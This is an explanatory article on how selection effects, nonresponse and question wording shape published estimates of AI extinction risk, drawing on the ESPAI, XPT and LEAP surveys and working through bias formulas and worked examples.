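# Selection effects on who forecasts AI risk and how to correct for them

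## What an AI risk estimate is and how selection can distort it

An AI risk estimate is the probability someone gives to artificial intelligence (AI) causing a disaster. The disaster is usually human extinction, and AI extinction risk is the probability that AI causes it by a stated date. Because there are no past cases to count, researchers ask people for their forecasts and publish an aggregate, such as the median or mean.

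These aggregates differ widely between groups. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and 3% among 29 AI experts. AI safety leaders who answered a February 2026 survey gave a median of 25%, but their question also counted permanent human disempowerment.

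Some of this gap comes from the wording of the questions, some perhaps from the years between them, and some from chance, since 29 people is a small sample. Some may also come from who was in each group. A selection effect is a shift in an aggregate that occurs because people with some answers are more likely than others to be in the sample. Asking more people of the same kind reduces the error due to chance but does not reduce the selection effect.

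The direction of the error is hard to guess from the numbers alone. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director allowed that superforecasters may know too little about the subject and that experts may be biased towards seeing danger.

### Who makes the estimates

Surveys of machine learning researchers go to people who publish on the methods behind modern AI. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts sends to researchers who have published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 replies.

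A superforecaster is someone chosen for high accuracy on short-run, mostly geopolitical, forecasting questions. The label comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to lead in a series of forecasting tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and border clashes, most of them due within a year. The project scored each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and each year selected roughly the most accurate 2% of its forecasters. Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters are as accurate in technical fields like AI, or over long periods.

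A domain expert is someone chosen for their knowledge of the field a question concerns, regardless of their forecasting record. For AI extinction risk, the relevant field is debatable. Someone who trains image classifiers and someone who studies how AI systems might escape control are both AI experts, but they may have chosen their work for very different reasons.

Self-selected communities are groups whose members chose to join rather than being drawn from a list. Examples include the forecasting website Metaculus, where anyone can register and answer questions, and the network of organisations that work on AI safety. Members often join partly because of their views about AI.

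### Describing opinion and finding the truth

People collect these estimates with two different aims, which call for different corrections. One is to describe the beliefs of a target population, the people whose opinion the estimate should represent. For example, a newspaper may want to know what AI researchers think about extinction. It can correct a lopsided sample by finding the missing researchers, or by counting some respondents more than others until the sample resembles the profession.

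The other aim is to make the estimate as accurate as possible. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention has this aim, so it has no particular need for a sample that mirrors the profession. It would rather hear from the people with the best judgment, and would give extra weight to those with a good record if past accuracy were evidence of accuracy on this question.

Even a perfectly representative sample of forecasters can give a wrong estimate, because the collective opinion it measures can be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares XPT forecasts with events on the first 38 questions to resolve. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%. One surprise is weak evidence about a forecaster's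 accuracy, but across four AI benchmarks the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

An estimate from an unrepresentative sample can still be accurate. Suppose some engineers notice cracks in a dam and form a group to warn the town below. Their average estimate of the chance of collapse would badly misstate what engineers in general believe, but it might still be the best available. People who worry about AI often see themselves in roughly this position, while their critics think they formed the group first and found the cracks afterwards. Surveying the group cannot settle that dispute, and track records have not settled it so far. The two XPT groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a participant's short-run accuracy and their view of long-run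 risks.

### Where selection enters

Selection starts when people choose a field, years before any survey. Someone who thinks AI extinction risk is negligible has little reason to build a career on preventing it. There are signs of a similar effect even among ordinary machine learning authors. On the ESPAI questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought little gave 5%. More thought may well produce better forecasts, but people may also think about the subject because they are already concerned, as Grace and colleagues point out about the same pattern in another question.

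A survey draws its invitations from a list called the sampling frame, which rarely matches the target population. For the 2023 ESPAI, the frame was people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues, which left out engineers whose employers keep their research private. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92% of them. The previous round had used only two of the six venues, but this mattered little, since the 2023 respondents from those two held much the same opinions as the full sample.

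Survey organisers may not invite everyone on their list. In 2022 the ESPAI team wrote to a random half of the listed authors because another survey was using the rest. Random selection adds some noise, but it cannot systematically favour people who are more worried about AI. By contrast, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety have to decide who counts as a leader, and their choice can easily depend on people's views about AI risk.

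Some people who are invited to take part in a survey do not, which survey researchers call unit nonresponse. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists the response rates for four groups of experts that two researchers polled in 2012–13 about when human-level AI would arrive. In the group with a special interest in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, 65% replied. In a Greek AI association, 10% did. The median year by which respondents saw an even chance of human-level AI was 2040 in the first group and 2050 in the Greek group. The pooled median was 2040, the same as the first group's, but a group of leading AI researchers with a 29% response rate had also said 2040. Some people may reply only because the subject interests them. A stronger case is motivated participation, in which people take part or refuse because of their views on the subject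 or on how others will use the result.

Item nonresponse means that a participant skips a question or leaves before reaching it. In the 2022 ESPAI, 27% of respondents left before the end, and in 2023, 5% did. The XPT is a rare case where the effect of departures can be seen, because the people who skipped its closing survey had already made their forecasts. Hadshar reports that the median tournament forecasts of those who stayed were 0.225% for 78 superforecasters and 2% for 21 AI experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. In groups this small, a few departures can move a median by chance, but both medians fell.

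Finally, people choose which results to publish and quote. The figures from the February 2026 survey cover only the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers publicly. A journalist could accurately report from the 2023 ESPAI that the median respondent gave 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, or that 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. The two reports would leave readers with different impressions.

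### How large the bias is

For a mean, a short formula gives the size of the distortion. Let m be the share of the population that does not respond, R the mean answer of the respondents and Q the mean answer that the nonrespondents would have given. The mean for the whole population is a weighted average of the two:

population mean = (1 − m) × R + m × Q

The survey reports R. Its bias is the difference between R and the population mean, which is R − (1 − m) × R − m × Q. The terms in R reduce to m × R, leaving:

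bias = m × (R − Q)

The bias equals the share of people who don't respond times the amount by which the respondents' mean exceeds the nonrespondents' mean. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, derive this by assuming that each person either always responds or never does. They add that giving each person a probability of responding is more realistic but changes the bias only slightly.

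Suppose a survey goes to 400 researchers. 40 worried researchers would put AI extinction risk at 42% and the other 360 would put it at 2%, so the population mean is 6%. The worried researchers are three times as likely to answer. The survey gets 100 replies, 25 from worried researchers and 75 from the others, and reports a mean of 12%. Only 15 of the 300 who don't reply are worried, and the mean for those 300 is 4%. The formula multiplies the share who didn't reply by the difference between the two groups' means. This gives 0.75 × (12 − 4) = 6 percentage points, which is the gap between the reported 12% and the population mean of 6%.

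A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 ESPAI, applied the same threefold difference in response rates to the survey's actual results. It would mean that only about 20% of the population would give a probability of at least 10%, rather than the 40% the survey suggested. The commenter thought such a large effect was implausible because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI, which gave worried people no obvious reason to respond at a higher rate.

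Because the formula multiplies the nonresponse rate by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents, the response rate alone is a poor guide to bias. Groves and Couper show this with household spending on clothes. When 5% of households do not respond and they spend $300 more than the rest, the survey mean is $15 too low. When 40% do not respond but spend only $27 more, it is $10.80 too low, a smaller error despite far more nonresponse. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measured bias. It also stresses that bias can differ between statistics from the same survey. For example, a survey of AI researchers could have little bias on when AI will fold laundry but a large bias on extinction risk.

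The practical difficulty is that researchers know the nonresponse rate but not the nonrespondents' mean, as *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of nonresponse in a large American social survey of 1980, points out. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, about 15% of those with working email addresses replied, and they gave extremely bad outcomes a mean probability of 9%. The mean for everyone invited could be anywhere from about 1%, if every nonrespondent would have said 0%, to about 86%, if they would all have said 100%. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out takes information or assumptions from outside the survey answers.

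The formula also covers people who went missing at an earlier stage, because someone the list omitted is as absent from the mean as someone who deleted the invitation. In every case it measures distance from the population's opinion, so the difference between the two aims still matters. If the evidence in the invented example supported a risk of 12%, the biased survey would have given the right answer, and a perfect census would have given an estimate half that size.

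### Why a median reacts differently

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. It is 2% in both the invented survey and the full population, even though selection has doubled the mean. The mean depends on the size of every answer, so a few very high ones pull it up. If the 25 worried respondents had said 90% instead of 42%, the mean would have risen from 12% to 24%. The median would have stayed at 2%, because it doesn't depend on how far above the middle those answers are.

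The same thing happens in real surveys. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The mean probability fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

Selection can still distort a median. People tend to give round numbers, so a small change in who replies can move the median from one round number to the next. In 2022, about 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. If slightly more worried researchers had replied, or slightly fewer of the others, the median would have risen from 5% to at least 10%, while the mean would have changed only a little. A median can also hide a minority's answers completely. In the invented survey, the median of 2% does not show that a quarter of the respondents said 42%.

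## Checking that two estimates answer the same question

Two groups can give different numbers just because researchers asked them different questions. Before attributing any of the gap to selection, a reader should compare the questions' outcomes, their horizons (the dates by which the outcomes must happen), any conditions respondents had to assume, and the answer formats.

The table lists some widely quoted estimates. Two rows come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated forecasting survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. Its experts are computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. The table gives the size of the whole panel at launch, but fewer people answer any one round. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), for example, drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters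 and 1,022 members of the public. LEAP's risk forecasts in the table come from Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

| Group | Date | People | How chosen | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers | October 2023 | 2,778 | Published at one of six AI venues | Long-run impact of AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | None | AI that beats people at every task exists at some point | 5% |
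| ESPAI researchers | October 2023 | About a quarter of the 2,778 | Random subset of the row above | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years | None | 5% |
| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 88 | Forecasting record | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | June–October 2022 | 29 | Knowledge of AI | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | None | 3% |
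| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Panel of over 300 | Standing in their field | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | None; slow progress; rapid progress | 5%; 2%; 10% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Position in AI safety | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | — | — | 25% |
| LEAP public sample | May–June 2026 | Panel of about 1,400 | Mostly participants in earlier studies, reweighted to match the US | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 35% |

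The highest median in the table belongs to the public, who were forecasting by far the mildest event.

### Outcome

The XPT counted humanity as extinct if its population fell below 5,000. The ESPAI asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment could leave billions of people alive, so one person could answer 0.4% to the XPT question and 5% to the ESPAI one without contradiction.

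Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the team chose the broader wording to include scenarios that would effectively end humanity without killing everyone. She accepts that one can't tell from the answers how much probability respondents put on literal extinction. She sees some evidence that extinction's share is low, since several respondents wrote in other dangers when they had the chance. A headline that reports the ESPAI result as a "5% risk of extinction" therefore probably overstates how likely the median researcher thinks extinction is.

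The XPT illustrates how much the choice of outcome can matter, because the same people forecast both human extinction from AI and a milder catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of humanity to die within five years. For 2100, the superforecasters' median was 2.13% for the catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, while the AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%. The experts' median was therefore about six times the superforecasters' for the catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Mistakenly comparing the experts' catastrophe figure with the superforecasters' extinction figure would give a gap of more than thirty times.

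Changing the outcome can also shift one group's estimates more than another's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The definition covered extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either a population below 1 million or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. It excluded a takeover in which AI systems run a growing economy and keep many people alive. When participants were also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, which cut the ratio from about 167 to 32. Everyone answered both questions,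 so selection could not have caused that change.

Estimates of "catastrophe" are especially hard to compare because studies define the word differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Veeramony and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their judgments after seeing the group's. According to Slattery's summary of the results, *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), the experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes over the next five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. LEAP's median expert gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi study counted anything that caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. LEAP's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, so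 an expert could consistently give both answers.

LEAP's panel shows the same dependence on severity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which presents Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups saw an even chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. They most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the sources, followed by military systems.

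Estimates can also differ in which causes they count. The median XPT expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and that figure comes from experts in several fields. The AI experts' 3% was for AI alone. Even when a question names AI as the cause, people may disagree about what counts as AI causing a catastrophe. The LEAP question covered catastrophes that AI directly causes, and it isn't obvious whether that includes one in which a terrorist group uses an AI model to design a virus. In their written reasons, some panelists argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated those other dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

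Small details in a definition can decide whether an event counts. In Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

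### Horizon

A longer horizon can't make an event less likely, since anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the LEAP experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Quoting only the 2030 figure would leave a very different impression from quoting only the 2100 figure.

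The horizon also affects how far apart two groups appear. These are the XPT medians for an AI catastrophe on the same scale:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Ratio | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Difference in percentage points | 0.34 | 4.27 | 9.87 |

As the horizon lengthens, the ratio shrinks and the difference in percentage points grows. Someone who wanted to play down the disagreement could accurately quote either the ratio for 2100 or the difference for 2030. The ratio is usually more informative for comparing small probabilities, because 0.01% and 0.35% would justify very different precautions even though they are only about a third of a percentage point apart.

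The ESPAI team gave each respondent one of three versions of its question about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random. The first was about future AI advances, with no deadline. The second added "within the next 100 years". The third, also without a deadline, covered only cases in which humans could not control advanced AI. The medians were 5%, 5% and 10%, respectively. Because of the random assignment, selection cannot explain the differences.

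Oddly, adding a deadline did not change the median, which could mean that respondents expected any disaster to come within a century, or that they paid little attention to the date. The loss-of-control version described only some of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so its probability should have been lower than that of the plain version, but its median was twice as high. Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. AI Impacts concludes, modestly, that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more. That seems fair, but a difference between 5% and 10% in two surveys of researchers would be too small to attribute to selection, since rewording alone has produced a difference that large.

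### Condition

Some forecasters give the probability of a disaster, and others give its probability if something else happens first. The ESPAI question about "extremely bad" outcomes is conditional. As quoted in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, it required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. The survey defines this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

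To compare a conditional forecast with an unconditional one, a reader needs the probability of the condition:

P(disaster) = P(condition) × P(disaster if the condition holds) + P(no condition) × P(disaster if it does not)

Suppose a researcher gives a 60% chance that such machines will exist by 2100, a 5% chance of an AI disaster by then if they do, and no chance of one otherwise. Their overall estimate of the chance of an AI disaster by 2100 is 0.6 × 5% = 3%.

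The probability of the condition may depend on wording. In the 2023 ESPAI, the combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Other respondents forecast when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which sounds like nearly the same thing, but their even-chance date was 2116. Turning the 5% into a forecast for 2100 would give quite different results depending on which date was used. The condition may not have mattered much here, because the question about extinction or disempowerment without that assumption also had a median of 5%.

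LEAP's Wave 9 offers a clearer view, because the experts forecast the same outcome under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The medians for an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
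| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A journalist could report that experts put the risk this century at 2%, 5% or 10%, and all three figures would come from the same panel in the same three weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute says that rapid progress increases the risk estimate roughly fivefold. This holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both argued that fast progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected earlier accidents to lead to protective rules.

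The experts also forecast catastrophes of the same size from any cause. With no scenario given, their median forecasts were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Under rapid progress, the median for 2100 was 15%. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

Forecasts of other outcomes depended less on the scenario. The experts' median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, an increase of about half. The experts also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would count as authoritarian in 2040. Two do now, China and Russia, and with no scenario given, the median expert expected little change. Under rapid progress, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance of four or more. Because the scenario's effect varies by outcome, a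 reader can't apply one standard discount to every conditional forecast.

Working backwards from the three LEAP medians does not give the probability that experts assigned to rapid progress. If slow and rapid were the only possibilities, the formula would give 24% from the 2030 figures, 25% from the 2050 figures and 38% from the 2100 figures. These should all be the same, because both scenarios describe the world in 2030. The calculation fails partly because the panel also had a moderate scenario, and partly because the formula applies to one person's probabilities and need not hold for the medians of a group.

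### A vote share mistaken for a probability

When LEAP published its first results in November 2025, its summary stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers on an online forum noticed that the institute had instead asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The 23% was therefore a forecast of the share of panelists who would choose the rapid-progress scenario.

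The share of the panel expected to vote for "rapid" can be very different from the probability that "rapid" wins the vote. A forecaster might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to see it as rapid. She answers 23%, though she gives "rapid" no chance of winning. Another forecaster might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that the whole panel votes for "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. He also expects an average share of 23%, which in his case equals the probability that "rapid" wins. Nobody can tell from the published number which forecaster is more typical.

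Asking about a future vote gives the institute a definite result to score. This is useful because the rapid scenario combines several achievements, such as AI writing prize-worthy novels and developing new cures for cancer, and some may arrive without the others. The institute's mistake was in how it reported the answers. There is little reason to blame careless answers, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

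The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to judge that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Panelists could make that judgment even if the world fell well short of the scenario. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists forecast when a rapid scenario would arrive, which is closer to what most readers want to know. Multiplying the 10% risk under rapid progress by the old 23% would be a mistake, and it is unnecessary because the panel has forecast the overall risk directly.

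### Whether the XPT gap persists

The XPT and LEAP can be compared because their questions match in outcome, horizon and condition. Both asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of people within five years, without asking them to assume a scenario. The XPT's AI experts gave 12% in 2022 and LEAP's experts gave 5% in 2026. Wording can explain little of this gap. The difference might reflect how the two groups were recruited, the mix of professions in LEAP, events between 2022 and 2026, or the small number of AI experts in the XPT. AI advanced quickly over those years, which presumably raised the estimates of people who expect faster progress to bring more danger, so a change of mind is not the most natural explanation for the lower figure.

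The evidence on superforecasters is less direct, because the institute's account of Wave 9 gives only the experts' medians for deaths on this scale. If superforecasters still gave about 2%, as they did in 2022, the ratio between the groups would have fallen from 5.6 to 2.3, entirely because the experts' estimate is lower. On the milder event of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the superforecasters were slightly higher than the experts, at 70% against 62%, so they don't give low numbers for every AI risk. But the XPT disagreement was about the deaths of a tenth or more of humanity, and agreement about smaller accidents doesn't show that it has gone away.

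### Answer format

Even when two questions specify the same event, date and condition, the way people enter their answers can change them. The XPT team also surveyed members of the public about human extinction. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When the team instead showed them examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

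The second version differed in two ways, so the experiment cannot show whether the examples or the format changed the answers. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suspected the format, since people see odds like "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries and percentages with things like elections. Another thought the long list of unlikely events had lowered the answers, and proposed swapping the examples by pairing lightning with percentages and coin tosses with "1 in X".

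Whether the effect extends to researchers matters a great deal when comparing them with other groups. An employee of the institute, speaking personally in the same discussion, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. The first commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since the original was a factor of nearly a million.

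AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that researchers who say 5% mean something tiny. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers were also confused attempts to express tiny chances. If seeing other small risks lowered people's estimates, the researchers who had thought most about the subject should have given lower numbers than the rest, but they did not. AI Impacts knows of only one experiment that found this effect, and points out that the lower numbers aren't necessarily more reliable.

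These are good arguments against the idea that researchers have a tiny number in mind and round it up. They work less well if many people have no number in mind until someone asks. A person who thinks extinction is "possible but unlikely" might answer 5% in one format and 1 in 100,000 in another, without feeling that either was a mistake. Format does affect researchers' answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the probability of high-level machine intelligence by fixed dates, and the other half for the dates at which it would reach fixed probabilities. The date for a 50% chance was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second. That factor of two is far smaller than the effect in the public survey. Giving a random half of a researcher sample the "1 in X" version would show how far the public result applies to researchers.

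### How much of one gap is wording

The researchers' 5% in the 100-year version of the ESPAI question is about 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38% in the XPT. Both groups answered in percentages, and neither had to assume that advanced AI would be built.

The two estimates' horizons differ by 23 years, 2100 against 2123. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe was 1.4 percentage points higher for 2100 than for 2050, an increase of 0.028 points per year. At that rate, another 23 years would raise it from 2.13% to about 2.8%, or 1.3 times as high. Multiplying the extinction forecast by the same factor accounts for only a small part of the gap.

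The difference in outcome could explain much more of the gap, because the researchers' question included disempowerment as well as extinction. No superforecaster in the XPT answered that question, but their forecast for the death of more than 10% of people, which was 5.6 times their forecast for extinction, can serve as a rough stand-in. If including disempowerment had the same effect, the superforecasters' answer to the ESPAI question would have been about 0.38% × 1.3 × 5.6, or 2.8%, and the researchers' answer would be less than twice as high. If the superforecasters thought disempowerment without extinction was very unlikely, their answer would have been about 0.5%, a tenth of the researchers'. Their answer could also have been above 2.8%, since a person might consider a bloodless loss of control more likely than mass death.

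The year of the survey probably explains little of the gap, because the summer 2022 ESPAI round, which overlapped with the XPT, had the same median of 5% on the plain version of the question. On these assumptions, wording accounts for a factor of 1.3 to about 7 in the thirteenfold gap. The remaining factor of roughly 2 to 10 could reflect selection, chance, any difference in how the two groups respond to percentages, and real differences in what researchers and superforecasters know.

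## Measuring nonresponse in surveys of machine learning researchers

The researchers' median of 5% could be higher than their profession's true median if worried researchers were more likely to answer. The 2023 ESPAI offers the best evidence on this because its team counted the people lost at each stage and compared respondents with people who never replied.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In its FAQ, posted on 31 October 2025, it promised the results "soon", but the 2023 round is still the latest with published results.

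### Where the 2023 survey lost people

| Stage | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 20,066 | – |
| Working addresses | 18,459 | 100% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 17.7% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15.0% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 14.4% |

Most of the nonresponse came from the roughly 15,200 people with working addresses who never opened the survey, so their reasons matter far more than anything that happened after people opened it.

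Grace and colleagues tried to keep opinions about risk from affecting who responded. They announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders, and offered $50 or an equivalent reward for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. Money and reminders should bring in people with no special interest in the subject. They also left risk out of the invitation, which described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

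The emails only partly concealed the survey's subject, because they named AI Impacts and linked to earlier rounds, which had received a lot of press coverage. In 2022 Katja Grace had sent invitations under different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and each combination of logos drew a response of 8–9% before reminders. She cautions that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the email too. Similar response rates also do not show that the same kinds of people replied, since a safety organisation's logo could attract some worried researchers and put off the same number of sceptics.

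### Leaving after seeing the questions

Someone who found the survey alarmist could close it, so counting the people who left partway is a reasonable way to look for sceptics whom the risk questions drove away. Of the people who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most frequently skipped question, at just under 10%, asked when AI could do the job of an AI researcher. Nobody skipped the question about extremely bad outcomes, but the software required an answer to continue.

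AI Impacts works through a worst case in which the 5% who left early were the 5% least worried. The true median would then be at the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers. If the least worried 5% of those who stayed also skipped the later question about extinction or disempowerment, the true median for that question would be at about the 45th percentile. The median answer would still be 5% in both cases.

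The 2022 round does not have the same protection, because 27% of respondents left before the end. In the worst case for a late question, all of them would have given low answers, and the true median would be at about the 32nd percentile of the finishers' answers, which could well be below 5%.

The 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing are harder to dismiss as a source of bias. They could see up to three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction, so AI Impacts thinks many left before reaching it. Among respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If all 492 would have given a lower probability, the share among everyone who opened the survey would be 49%, and the median would fall below 5%. If half would have given a lower probability and the other half resembled the respondents, the share would be 54%. The second case is more plausible,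 but even then the majority is smaller than the 95% completion rate suggests.

AI Impacts also argues that if the questions drove away so few people who saw them, they probably deterred few who only expected them. This does not quite follow. The $50 payment for finishing would have persuaded some irritated researchers to carry on, and completion rates don't count sceptics who disliked this kind of survey enough to delete the email.

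### Comparing respondents with people who did not reply

Survey teams can use public information about researchers' careers to compare those who responded with those who didn't. The ESPAI team took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and looked up their gender, region, citations, PhD start year and whether they worked in industry or academia.

| Group | How often they responded | What the group's respondents thought |
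|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Median risk of at least 5% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| People with 1,000 or more citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | Seniority made little difference |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | Advanced AI sooner, and higher risk |

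The figures for industry and for women use a different baseline from the other two. AI Impacts' FAQ describes the 66% as women's response rate relative to the base rate, but under the paper's definition, women responded at about 70% of the average rate. The opinions reported for Asia are those of people who took their first degrees there.

These gaps have little effect on the headline estimate. Only around one in ten researchers in either sample was a woman. Suppose women were 8% of respondents and 12% of nonrespondents, which fits the published ratio. Even if men's mean estimate of the risk were 10 percentage points higher than women's, restoring the balance would lower the overall mean by only about a third of a point. Correcting for the shortage of researchers from Asia would raise the mean, since respondents from Asia saw more danger than the rest.

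AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% among industry respondents, among academic respondents, and among people with first degrees from each of the US, Europe and Asia. If at least half of every group gave 5% or more, then at least half of any mixture of those groups did too. Correcting the balance between industry and academia, or between those regions, therefore could not push the median below 5%.

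The comparison cannot detect selection within a group. Two men may have started their PhDs in the same year and work in the same department, but disagree about extinction. If the worried one is more likely to answer, the sample can match the profession on every recorded characteristic and still misstate its opinion. Most of the characteristics also had no statistically significant relationship with respondents' views on how AI would turn out, which is why correcting for them changes so little and why a good match on them is weak evidence of a good match on opinion.

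### Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject

A more direct approach is to look for enthusiasts in the sample. The team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", for which the survey gave the example of someone who had a particular interest in the subject. When asked about the timing of such machines, 7.6% chose the same answer.

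People who work on AI safety probably answered more often than others. AI Impacts says that a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. Most such researchers would presumably have chosen "a great deal", so the 10.3% of respondents who chose it are a rough upper limit on their share of the sample. Even if all of that 10.3% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5% and were removed, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%, so the median would not change.

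AI Impacts narrows the sample further, to respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. This group's median was also 5%. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to publicise it, so this is good evidence that the 5% median was not caused by strongly worried researchers choosing to respond.

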